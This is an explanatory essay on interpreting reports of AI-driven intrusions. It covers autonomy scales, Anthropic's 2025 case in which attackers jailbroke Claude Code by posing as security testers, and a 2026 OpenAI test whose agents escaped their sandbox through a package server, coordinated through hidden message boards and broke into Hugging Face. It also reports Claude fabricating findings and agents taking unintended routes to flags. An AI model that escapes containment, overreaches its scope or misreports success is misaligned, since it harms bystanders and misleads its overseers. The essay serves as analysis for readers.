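# Reading reports of AI-driven intrusions: what the model did, what people directed and what the test allowed

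## What it means to say that an AI carried out an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system. The intruder guesses a password, exploits a flaw in a program or tricks an employee, and then reads, copies or changes what the system holds. Until recently, a person took each of those steps or wrote a script to take them. Since 2025, AI developers, government testers and victims have published accounts of intrusions in which an AI model worked out many of the steps as it went along. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that attackers had used its coding product, Claude Code, to run an espionage campaign. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had targeted real organisations outside the test.

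The headline "AI carried out a cyberattack" would fit any of these cases, but people wanted only the espionage break-ins, not the ones during the tests. Telling such cases apart requires some terms, most of which describe the software around the model.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or contact another computer. To make it act, developers wrap it in software called a harness, or scaffolding, which sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next request. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

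An agent is a model running in such a loop, taking many steps without a human message between them. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats his definition as compatible with its own. The operator is whoever gives the agent its task and runs it, whether a thief, a developer or a testing institute.

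Saying that a model chose a step means only that the step came from the model's output, not from a person's instruction or a fixed line in the harness. The boundary can be hard to draw because the harness shapes what the model can ask for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together, and the same applies to attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They expect the most dangerous attackers to stand out more for the scaffolding they build than for the techniques they ask for.

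Their figures also show that much AI-assisted hacking falls short of an AI doing the whole job. Of the 832 account holders, 69% used the model to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, in which an intruder already inside a network moves from machine to machine. The sample includes only accounts that one company caught and could describe in detail, so these percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

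Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the actions, the tools' outputs and the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, known as its chain of thought. That reasoning may not be a full or faithful account of why the model acted. The transcript is also not proof of what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, in an intrusion, an agent's statement that it has copied a password file is weaker evidence than the victim's server log.

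### How testers build a hacking test

Before a model's release, developers and government institutes test how well it can hack, so that they know what safeguards it needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes it, the tester gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that secret data (the flag) is on another machine on the network, and leaves it to break in by whatever method it finds. Anthropic started in February 2025 with 40 such challenges.

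Larger tests use a cyber range, a network that mimics real systems. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, some tasks involve breaking in through web applications, and others start after the break-in, inside a network like a company's. Its software records a trace of each run and checks successes against evidence.

The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. One barrier separates the agent from the tester's machines and another separates it from the internet, but testers sometimes leave the internet side open on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute did so because agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Anthropic runs most of its hacking tests without an internet connection and tells the model so. An agent that reaches the internet may therefore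 have broken out, used a connection the testers meant it to have, or found one they believed they had closed.

Testers also often switch off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in released products, because a blocked request would not show what the model could do for somebody who got past the filter. The models in the tests that Anthropic reviewed had still gone through safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. But results from tests without classifiers describe a model under more permissive conditions than the public gets, and switching the classifiers off is safe only if the test environment actually contains the agent.

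Test ranges often include lifelike details because testers want to know how a model would perform against real networks. As Anthropic points out, a realistic-looking target is therefore not a clear sign to the model that it has left the exercise.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Reports of AI intrusions lean heavily on the word "autonomous", and it can mean at least three things.

A run can be unattended, meaning that no person sends the agent a message between steps. Anthropic took a rough measure of this by timing how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or its user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand stretches lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The company treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product. The same model can run unattended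 for one customer and wait for approval of every command for another.

A run can also be self-directed, meaning that no person chose the goal or the target. A person may choose the goal without choosing the target, as when an attacker wants money and leaves the agent to find somebody to rob. Choosing subgoals does not make a run self-directed. An agent told to retrieve a file may decide that it first needs a password, but it is still planning toward a goal that somebody else supplied.

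Finally, an agent can act against its operator's wishes. The agent's scope is the set of systems and methods that the operator has authorised. Any action outside the intended scope is unsanctioned, whether it breaks a written rule or is something nobody thought to forbid. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Breaking a written rule is stronger evidence of a problem with the model, since an action that nobody forbade also reflects on the people who wrote the instructions.

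In an invented case, a hospital hires a security firm to test a copy of its booking system. A tester gives an agent the copy's network address, asks it to get in and read one particular file, and forbids it to touch anything else. The tester then leaves for lunch. Over the next two hours, the agent issues 240 commands. After several approaches fail, it finds an old password in a backup, logs in, reads the file and stops.

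The run was unattended, because nobody typed anything between the first command and the last. The tester chose both the goal and the machine, so the run was not self-directed, and everything the agent did was authorized. A press release could still describe the run as a fully autonomous AI break-in to a hospital booking system, which would be misleading but not quite false.

Small changes to this case would change how it should be described. If the tester had asked for a way into "anything the hospital runs", the agent would have picked the target, though the tester would still have set the goal. If the agent had emailed the receptionist while posing as technical support, that step would have been unsanctioned. If the address in its instructions had contained one wrong digit, the agent might have broken into the live system while following those instructions as written.

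### What the published scales grade

Several research groups have published scales of agent autonomy, and reports sometimes borrow their levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Its five levels are based on the user's role. At level 1 the user is an "operator", here meaning someone who drives the work and calls on the agent for help. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, where the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an off-switch. To find an agent's level, the paper proposes first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen pass rate, the testers repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice,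 and so on until it passes.

The hospital run would be rated level 4 or 5, depending on whether the agent could have asked the tester for help when it got stuck. That rating fairly describes how unattended the agent was. It doesn't show who picked the target, since Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same user request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The rating also doesn't show whether the agent kept to its limits, because an agent can follow or break its rules whether its user is working alongside it or nobody is watching.

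A count of human interventions can overstate how much people directed an intrusion, since an attacker who clicks "yes" forty times may not have made forty decisions. Feng and colleagues note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do what another does alone, the two pose similar risks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, address goals more directly by grading them separately from autonomy. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, total dependence on the people directing the system, to A.5, no oversight. On their scale for goal complexity, only an agent at the top level generates its own goal structures without bound. They also grade an agent's power to affect its surroundings, partly by whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reachable only through human intermediaries. A live web server doesn't fit well into any of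 the three categories. Grading also requires knowing which kind of environment the agent is in, and testers are wrong about this when a connection they believe is closed is open.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) sorts hacking tools into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the planning, scanning, exploiting and repairing they do by themselves. Its conclusion that no tool had reached level 5 dates from mid-2025 and is a poor guide to the present, but its main example is still useful. The company XBOW advertised an AI penetration tester (a tool that breaks into systems with permission, to find their weaknesses) as "fully autonomous" and needing no human input, yet its security team reviewed the findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform where researchers report software flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, whose own group builds a hacking agent, argues that a system is not fully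 autonomous if a human can veto its results at any point. The review does undermine the claim that the tool needed no human input, but this test seems too strict for deciding who carried out an intrusion, because people who only filter finished reports did not find the flaws.

The same level number means different things on different scales. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 3 agent plans and acts over long stretches while consulting its user. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, level 3 is a "semi-automated" tool that needs a person for unusual cases. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts 39 of 47 offensive research systems at level 3 of its own scale, and describes offensive systems as running largely without human approval, often inside sandboxes. Readers can therefore learn little from "level 3" in an incident report unless the report names the scale.

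Security companies sort attacks on a different scale. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* divides attacks that use AI into three kinds. In AI-generated attacks, a model produces a script or a scam email and a human takes over. In AI-augmented attacks, a model supports an existing capability during the attack. In AI-orchestrated attacks, a human sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. These categories are useful for deliberate attacks, and the other half of the taxonomy covers attacks on AI systems. Neither half has an obvious place for an agent that breaks into a stranger's server during a test, with no malicious person involved.

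### Five questions for any report

Since no single grade covers all of this, it is better to ask about the parts separately.

1. Who set the objective? The opening instruction usually answers this, if the publisher releases it. "Retrieve the flag" and "steal this ministry's email" are both human objectives.
2. Who chose the target? A person may name one machine, hand over a list, or leave the field open. An agent may also mistake one target for another.
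3. Who decided the steps between? Lists of hacking techniques seldom help. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their data to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and found that it had no entries for an AI chaining the stages together or changing course by itself. An analyst can therefore document every technique in an attack without recording who decided to use it.
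4. What did the environment allow or hide? This takes in the tools, the network connections, the filters, and anything false or missing in what the operator told the agent.
5. What record supports the account, and who holds it? *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Developers and deployers may hold material that others lack, including the chain of thought.

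Even a candid publisher may not see all the human work, so it still matters what its records cover. Anthropic estimated that 67% of tool calls on highly complex tasks, a category that includes hunting for unknown software flaws, had some human involvement. It regards that as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. But it also warns that when an agent looks autonomous in its traffic, people the company cannot see may review the agent's work later.

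### Why the answers matter

The right remedy depends on the answers. When a person directs an agent to attack a victim, the problem is misuse, and the developer can ban the account and block such requests. Guru and colleagues describe both measures, along with a verification programme that lets defenders keep using the models for work that resembles an attack. If the test was faulty, testers should check every route to the internet before the run starts, monitor the run live, and prove that the task can be solved in the intended way. If the model went past a limit it had reason to recognise, its training needs attention, and the wording of the limit may too.

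Fixing the wrong cause leaves the real one in place. If a tester's open internet connection allowed the intrusion, banning accounts will not close that connection. Closing it contains the model but does not change how the model behaves, and customers whose work requires internet access may later use the same model.

One incident can also need all three repairs. Suppose the hospital tester did mistype the address, and the agent saw real patients' names, wrote in its reasoning that the system looked live, and carried on anyway. A person ordered the attack, an error in the setup pointed it at the wrong machine, and the model continued when it should have stopped. Anthropic has an interest in how its own July 2026 incidents are classified, because it sells the model. It placed them nearer to operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, but granted that there is "not a perfectly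 sharp distinction" between the two.

Publishers also tend to announce the fixes they can make themselves. AISI, which tests other organisations' models, promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks. Anthropic, which trains its own models, announced similar measures along with more training.

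## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". It described the case in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and in a shorter post with the same title on its website. It had noticed the activity in mid-September. Anthropic labelled the attackers GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its term for people who abuse AI) and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them.

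The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four. But the article also attributes some quotations to Anthropic's report that do not appear in it, such as "10-15 skilled operators", so "a handful" is the safer figure.

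Anthropic's central claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the web post, it added that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, did not publish how it arrived at either number.

### What people built beforehand

The attackers built a harness (Anthropic calls it a framework) around Claude Code. It used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software, to give Claude a web browser, remote command lines, network scanners, password crackers and similar tools. Most of these were free programs that professional security testers also use. The harness divided each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept the results so work could continue over several days.

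In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. After that, he said, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

It is unclear how much of the coordination Claude did. At one point in the report, Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestration system that broke attacks down into tasks. A paragraph later, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose "orchestration logic" keeps track of the attack and manages the move from one phase to the next. If that logic was ordinary code, some of what looks like AI autonomy came from a program people wrote in advance.

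People also had to get Claude to cooperate. According to the report, the operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing. (According to the web post, they told Claude that it was the employee.) Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress on 17 December 2025 that the attackers created many accounts and routed their traffic through a network that hid its origin (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said each instance of Claude worked on one piece of an attack, and the pieces often looked harmless separately. Because Claude had false information about the job and saw little of the whole attack, the case is weak evidence of what it would have done if the attackers had told it the truth.

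### Who did what in each phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, an operator chose and input a target, with almost no involvement from Claude.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude worked on several targets at once, listing the services running on their systems, studying how users logged in and noting possible weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions it also mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable databases. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent its list of assets back to the operator and did not continue until a person had reviewed it.

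In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a flaw in a target's server, researched it, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. An operator then read the findings and approved the exploitation, and Claude used the code to get inside. Claude's part took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes. Claude had apparently tried the exploit on the target before asking for approval, so the first hostile act came before the operator approved the full break-in.

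Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems to find out what each one gave access to. Operators reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. According to Anthropic, Claude was most autonomous in the fifth phase, the search for data. In Anthropic's example, Claude logged in to a database, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the material by its value to an intelligence service. This took two to six hours. An operator then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

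The sixth phase was documentation, but Claude wrote it throughout the campaign. These files let operators resume after a break or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 later handed its access to other teams.

The runs were largely unattended between approvals, but people had set the goal and picked the target organisations. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude pursued an aim of its own.

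Graham testified in writing that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" and that the models requested permission before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials or deciding what data to take. Graham did not explain whether the attack would have failed without a person at those points or whether the attackers simply wanted the final say. A state agency has obvious reasons to want the final say before breaking into a foreign government. If the approvals were optional, another attacker could leave them out.

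### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic never says what unit it used to measure AI's share of the work. Its report says AI executed 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" and later says "all tactical work", while it puts human engagement at 10 to 20% of "total effort". Its web post gives the same 80 to 90% as a share of the campaign. PC Gamer pointed out the difference in *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* but could not tell whether only the wording had changed.

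Graham gave two more versions in his testimony. In the spoken statement, he said Claude automated about 80 to 90% of "the work that previously required humans to do". In the written one, he said it automated that share of "campaign tasks", and that people did the rest, which was reviewing its output and directing it. Neither version clearly includes building the harness.

The share of an intrusion credited to the model can change greatly with the unit used to measure it. In a hypothetical intrusion, 995 of the 1,000 logged actions are the model's and five are human approvals, each of which moves the attack to its next phase. The agent runs for 20 hours. People spend five hours reading and checking its results, after spending 100 hours building the harness.

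| What is counted | AI | People | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions in the log | 995 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Decisions to change phase | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Hours during the intrusion | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Hours including building the harness | 20 | 105 | 16% |

All four rows describe the same attack. The figure in the last row also depends on how often the attackers reuse the harness. If they ran 30 intrusions like this one, the time it took to build the harness would be spread over all of them, and the AI share of the hours would rise to 71%.

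The times in Anthropic's two examples allow a rough check on the real figure. Claude accounts for 95 to 97% of the hours if we compare its shortest time with the operator's shortest, or its longest with the operator's longest. The lowest possible share, from Claude's shortest time and the operator's longest, is 86%. These shares are mostly above the published range, so Anthropic either counted something other than hours or included human work that the examples leave out. Hours are a poor measure of labour anyway, because they include time the agent spends waiting for a scanner to finish.

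A comparison with a human team might be closer to what Anthropic had in mind. Klein and Graham both estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, and Graham described the result as a ten-person team under one human operator. Counting the operator, the AI's share would be ten out of eleven, or 91%, near the top of the range. But Graham called the team size a preliminary estimate, and Anthropic does not say it derived the percentage this way.

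The report's supporting evidence is "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". This is good evidence that nobody typed each command, but weaker evidence about who decided what to do next. A conventional scanner can also send requests faster than a person can, and it makes only the decisions its programmers wrote into it.

The timing of the activity also points to human involvement. To support the attribution to China, Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Software doesn't need time off, so if activity stopped when the operators went home, the campaign depended on somebody being at a desk more than the phrase "largely autonomous" suggests. The pattern is compatible with light supervision, though, because an operator who starts a four-hour run and then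 approves the result would also leave traces only during the working day.

The four to six decision points are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic sometimes uses "campaign" for the whole operation and sometimes for the attack on one target. Under the second meaning, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 critical decisions if every attack had run to its end, but most did not. Anthropic also does not say what made a decision critical or how often people corrected the agents between those decisions.

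The percentage is best taken as a rough estimate that Claude did most of the hands-on work after an operator entered a target, and it does not measure who controlled the attack.

### The model's errors and Anthropic's correction

Claude's errors also made extra work for its operators. Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", but did not publish an error rate. Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham told Congress that it also sometimes reported success when it had failed.

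Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting two to ten minutes. A person can try a stolen password in seconds, but deciding whether a batch of documents is really secret could take an analyst all afternoon. Either the operators checked less than Anthropic implies, or they did much of the checking outside the times it lists.

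These errors also make Claude's own reports of success even weaker evidence than an agent's reports usually are. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions, but it does not say how, or whether any victim confirmed an intrusion from its own logs.

Anthropic also misstated the attack's speed. Its web post originally said that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the correction at the bottom of the page. At three requests per second, 3,000 requests take almost 17 minutes rather than about one second. The full report gives the lower rate, which is still too fast for a person at a keyboard. The correction therefore does not weaken the case that the attack was automated, but it removes a detail that had made the attack sound far beyond what a human team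 could do.

### What outside experts disputed

Much of the early criticism was about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and had no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that organisations can look for in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had agreements, but did not want to make them public.

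That reply deals with part of the complaint. Private sharing can help the defenders who receive the data, but it doesn't let anybody else check the account. Indicators would not have confirmed the percentage either, because a network address doesn't show whether a person or a model chose to connect to it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which would help more. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case, but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had really accelerated.

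Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted that the attack was 90% autonomous. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. His request for logs now looks more reasonable than his disbelief. At the December hearing, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. This does not prove what GTG-1002 did, but it makes the general capability hard to dismiss.

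Another objection was that the attackers had used ordinary tools. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," Beaumont told Ars Technica, which compared the advance to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit. Anthropic itself reported that the attackers relied on open-source programs, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The company argues that this makes the case more worrying, since other groups can get the same tools.

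Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, took a similar view in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He called the attacks themselves trivial and thought what was new was how far the AI coordinated them. This seems a fair answer to the point about tools. Somebody still has to read an old scanner's output and decide what to try next, and Anthropic claims that Claude did much of that.

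Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as a "hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, doubted the 90% figure, and suggested that existing frameworks and scripts could bring similar gains. Testing that suggestion would require comparing the campaign with the same attacks run by scripts alone, and Anthropic offers no such comparison. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible, including the splitting of tasks and the invented findings, but thought the story was probably overstated.

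Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Klein told CyberScoop that it could let one operator do far more. That could be useful even with a low success rate, if each extra attempt takes few resources. But outsiders can't tell whether the rate was low for this kind of target, because the report doesn't give a success rate for human teams.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in claiming that Claude did the work of ten hackers, because the claim advertises Claude. Its report goes on to recommend AI to security teams. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise thought that AI sped things up for a tiny fraction of attackers without changing the threat much, and remarked that "hype is good for bidnez". But Anthropic also risked bad publicity by disclosing that the attackers had fooled its model, that it took up to two weeks from their first confirmed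 offensive activity to detect them, and that Claude made things up. The commercial interest is a reason to ask how Anthropic arrived at the percentage, but it does not show that the percentage is wrong.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they could have used a private model. Using Claude exposed them to an American company that looks for misuse. She suggested that they may have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington, but CyberScoop's article contains no direct evidence for this motive. Anthropic based its attribution on the hidden network, the choice of targets and the working hours, and Klein said the company was holding back further evidence.

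### The same events in MITRE's catalogue and in Congress

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes the campaign primarily as the work of people. MITRE writes in its summary that "human operators used Claude Code agents" to automate their operations. The adversary is the subject of nearly every row in its list of techniques. For example, the adversary used Claude Code to scan, to query databases and to create a hidden account. MITRE lists access to Claude Code among the capabilities that the attackers obtained, alongside their scanners and password crackers. MITRE is also a little more cautious about who the attackers were, writing of a "likely China nexus".

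MITRE's entry follows Anthropic's account closely and keeps its claim of "minimal human involvement", so it should not be read as an independent finding that people did more. Because the catalogue describes what adversaries do, it presents any tool as something an adversary used. Still, MITRE's phrasing has an advantage over "Claude extracted the credentials" because it names both the people responsible and the software that carried out the step.

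American politicians differed in how they described the mix of human direction and AI autonomy. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote that hackers had "directed" the AI system to "autonomously conduct" the campaign. The two descriptions are consistent if the direction consisted of goals and approvals. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said in a prepared statement that such attacks now needed "little-to-no human intervention". In testimony for the same session, Graham listed the need for a human operator among the campaign's critical limitations.

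### What Anthropic's later reports add

In August 2025, Anthropic described AI-assisted break-ins under the name "vibe hacking". In its November report, it said people had remained "very much in the loop" in those cases and directed the operations. It presented GTG-1002 as a shift to more autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September 2026 and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised its message as humans often being overseers rather than hands-on operators. By then Anthropic was using "vibe hacking" for a looser arrangement, in which an operator gives the AI a general goal and leaves it to work until the task is complete. Often the operator does not understand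 the victim's systems at all. Readers can therefore tell little from the term alone about how closely people directed an attack.

Anthropic says GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by public frameworks that provide much of the same scaffolding. If so, Klein's remark about the hardest part of the job applies less to later attackers, who can download much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Anthropic at one point writes "GTG-10002, as previously reported", apparently meaning GTG-1002.

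In one of the cases, a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, ran agents against companies' web applications without human supervision. The same workflow found weaknesses and exploited them, whereas in GTG-1002's 2025 campaign an operator approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them. This supports the view that attackers can choose whether to require such approval, at least for some targets. GTG-50020 also ran a second workflow, which Anthropic labels "human-directed", with a file defining the scope for each target.

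Other groups also combined human direction with automation. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, made each targeting decision itself, but its agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, and scheduled jobs harvested stolen accounts without human involvement. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had 13 agents collecting public material on a schedule. Its operators worked hands-on only against victims in China, while their automated workflows covered targets around the world. A single percentage for either group would average jobs that people ran in quite different ways.

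The report also partly answers Beaumont, since Anthropic published technical indicators for several of the new cases. But readers still have to rely on the company's account of how the work was divided between people and AI. It writes, for instance, that agents performed "nearly all of the work" when an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens from more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. As in 2025, it does not explain how it measured this. Anthropic also warns that it chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

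Across the range, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents brought back. It also distinguished how autonomous an attack was from how much harm it did, which the 2025 report had not done. Automation lets an attacker reach more victims at lower cost, but a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in the 2026 report.

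## The OpenAI test that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as a target, whereas people chose the organisations that Claude Code attacked in the 2025 espionage campaign. The OpenAI agents were supposed to attack practice targets in a closed environment. Still, people had told them to exploit software, reduced their tendency to refuse, given some of them tasks that may have had no solution, and let a run continue after an alert.

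Most of the detail about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August 2026. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings.

### The test and its environment

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the core of the Linux operating system and 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must gain enough control of a practice machine to read a flag it has no permission to read. A second AI model reads the transcript to check that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

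That check was necessary because GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 90 of its 210 flags by a route the task did not intend. Sometimes an agent concluded that the given flaw was unusable and looked for new ones. Wang and colleagues also warned that some tasks might be impossible, since they did not have a working attack for every flaw.

In July, OpenAI ran the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that only a few of its staff used. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Programming often requires packages, ready-made software that people normally download from public websites, so the sandboxes could reach one shared service inside OpenAI's network. This service was JFrog's Artifactory, which downloads packages through its own internet connection and stores copies.

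### An alert, an outage and a restart

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May. Some wrote notes in it for other agents to find, and some got it to fetch web pages for them. Fetching pages this way exploits a weakness called server-side request forgery, which lets someone use a server to send requests to websites they can't reach themselves.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens to turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

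The agents kept their access until 4 July, when they overloaded Artifactory and it went down. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had administrator-level control. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and removed the sandboxes' shared credential. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

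### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

By 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again. That afternoon they also had a new message board, this time in folder names.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The application ran CyberGym, a related benchmark, and the agents used it as a base for their later activity. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working login tokens for Hugging Face in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

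The attack on Hugging Face's own servers began early on 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset that caused the server processing it to return some of its private files, which contained credentials. By 16:07, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines through a template injection, a flaw in which a program treats part of a user's file as code. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had deep access to several clusters, or groups of servers managed together.

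Altogether, agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, messaging system and private network. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to the company's code, but nobody accepted it.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the figures by day, including 7,677 on 11 July. Most of the actions led nowhere. In conclusions quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company called the individual weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human could have found them too, but the agents could try more paths.

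### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with a language model that sorts security signals. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, the company did not know who was responsible or which model was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to "an autonomous agent framework" that appeared to be built on a harness for security research.

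Hugging Face had fairly good evidence of an AI agent, with more than 17,000 recorded events from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and its guess about the harness was close. But it also described the attack as AI-driven "end to end", which its logs could only partly support. As with GTG-1002, no one could tell from the speed and volume of the activity whether a person had chosen the victim.

Hugging Face suggested that the model was either a hosted one that somebody had tricked past its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one (a model that anybody can download and run). Neither was right, because the models were running at OpenAI, which had made them and had reduced the safeguards for a test. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the case to law enforcement, which was sensible given what it knew.

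A server's log can record which account sent a request, where the request came from and what it did. The agents had used other people's accounts, worked from a stranger's application and passed commands through public websites, so many of these traces led to bystanders. The one better clue was the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which OpenAI says turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name or understood what it meant. Even that name would not have settled who was responsible, because an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI's server first.

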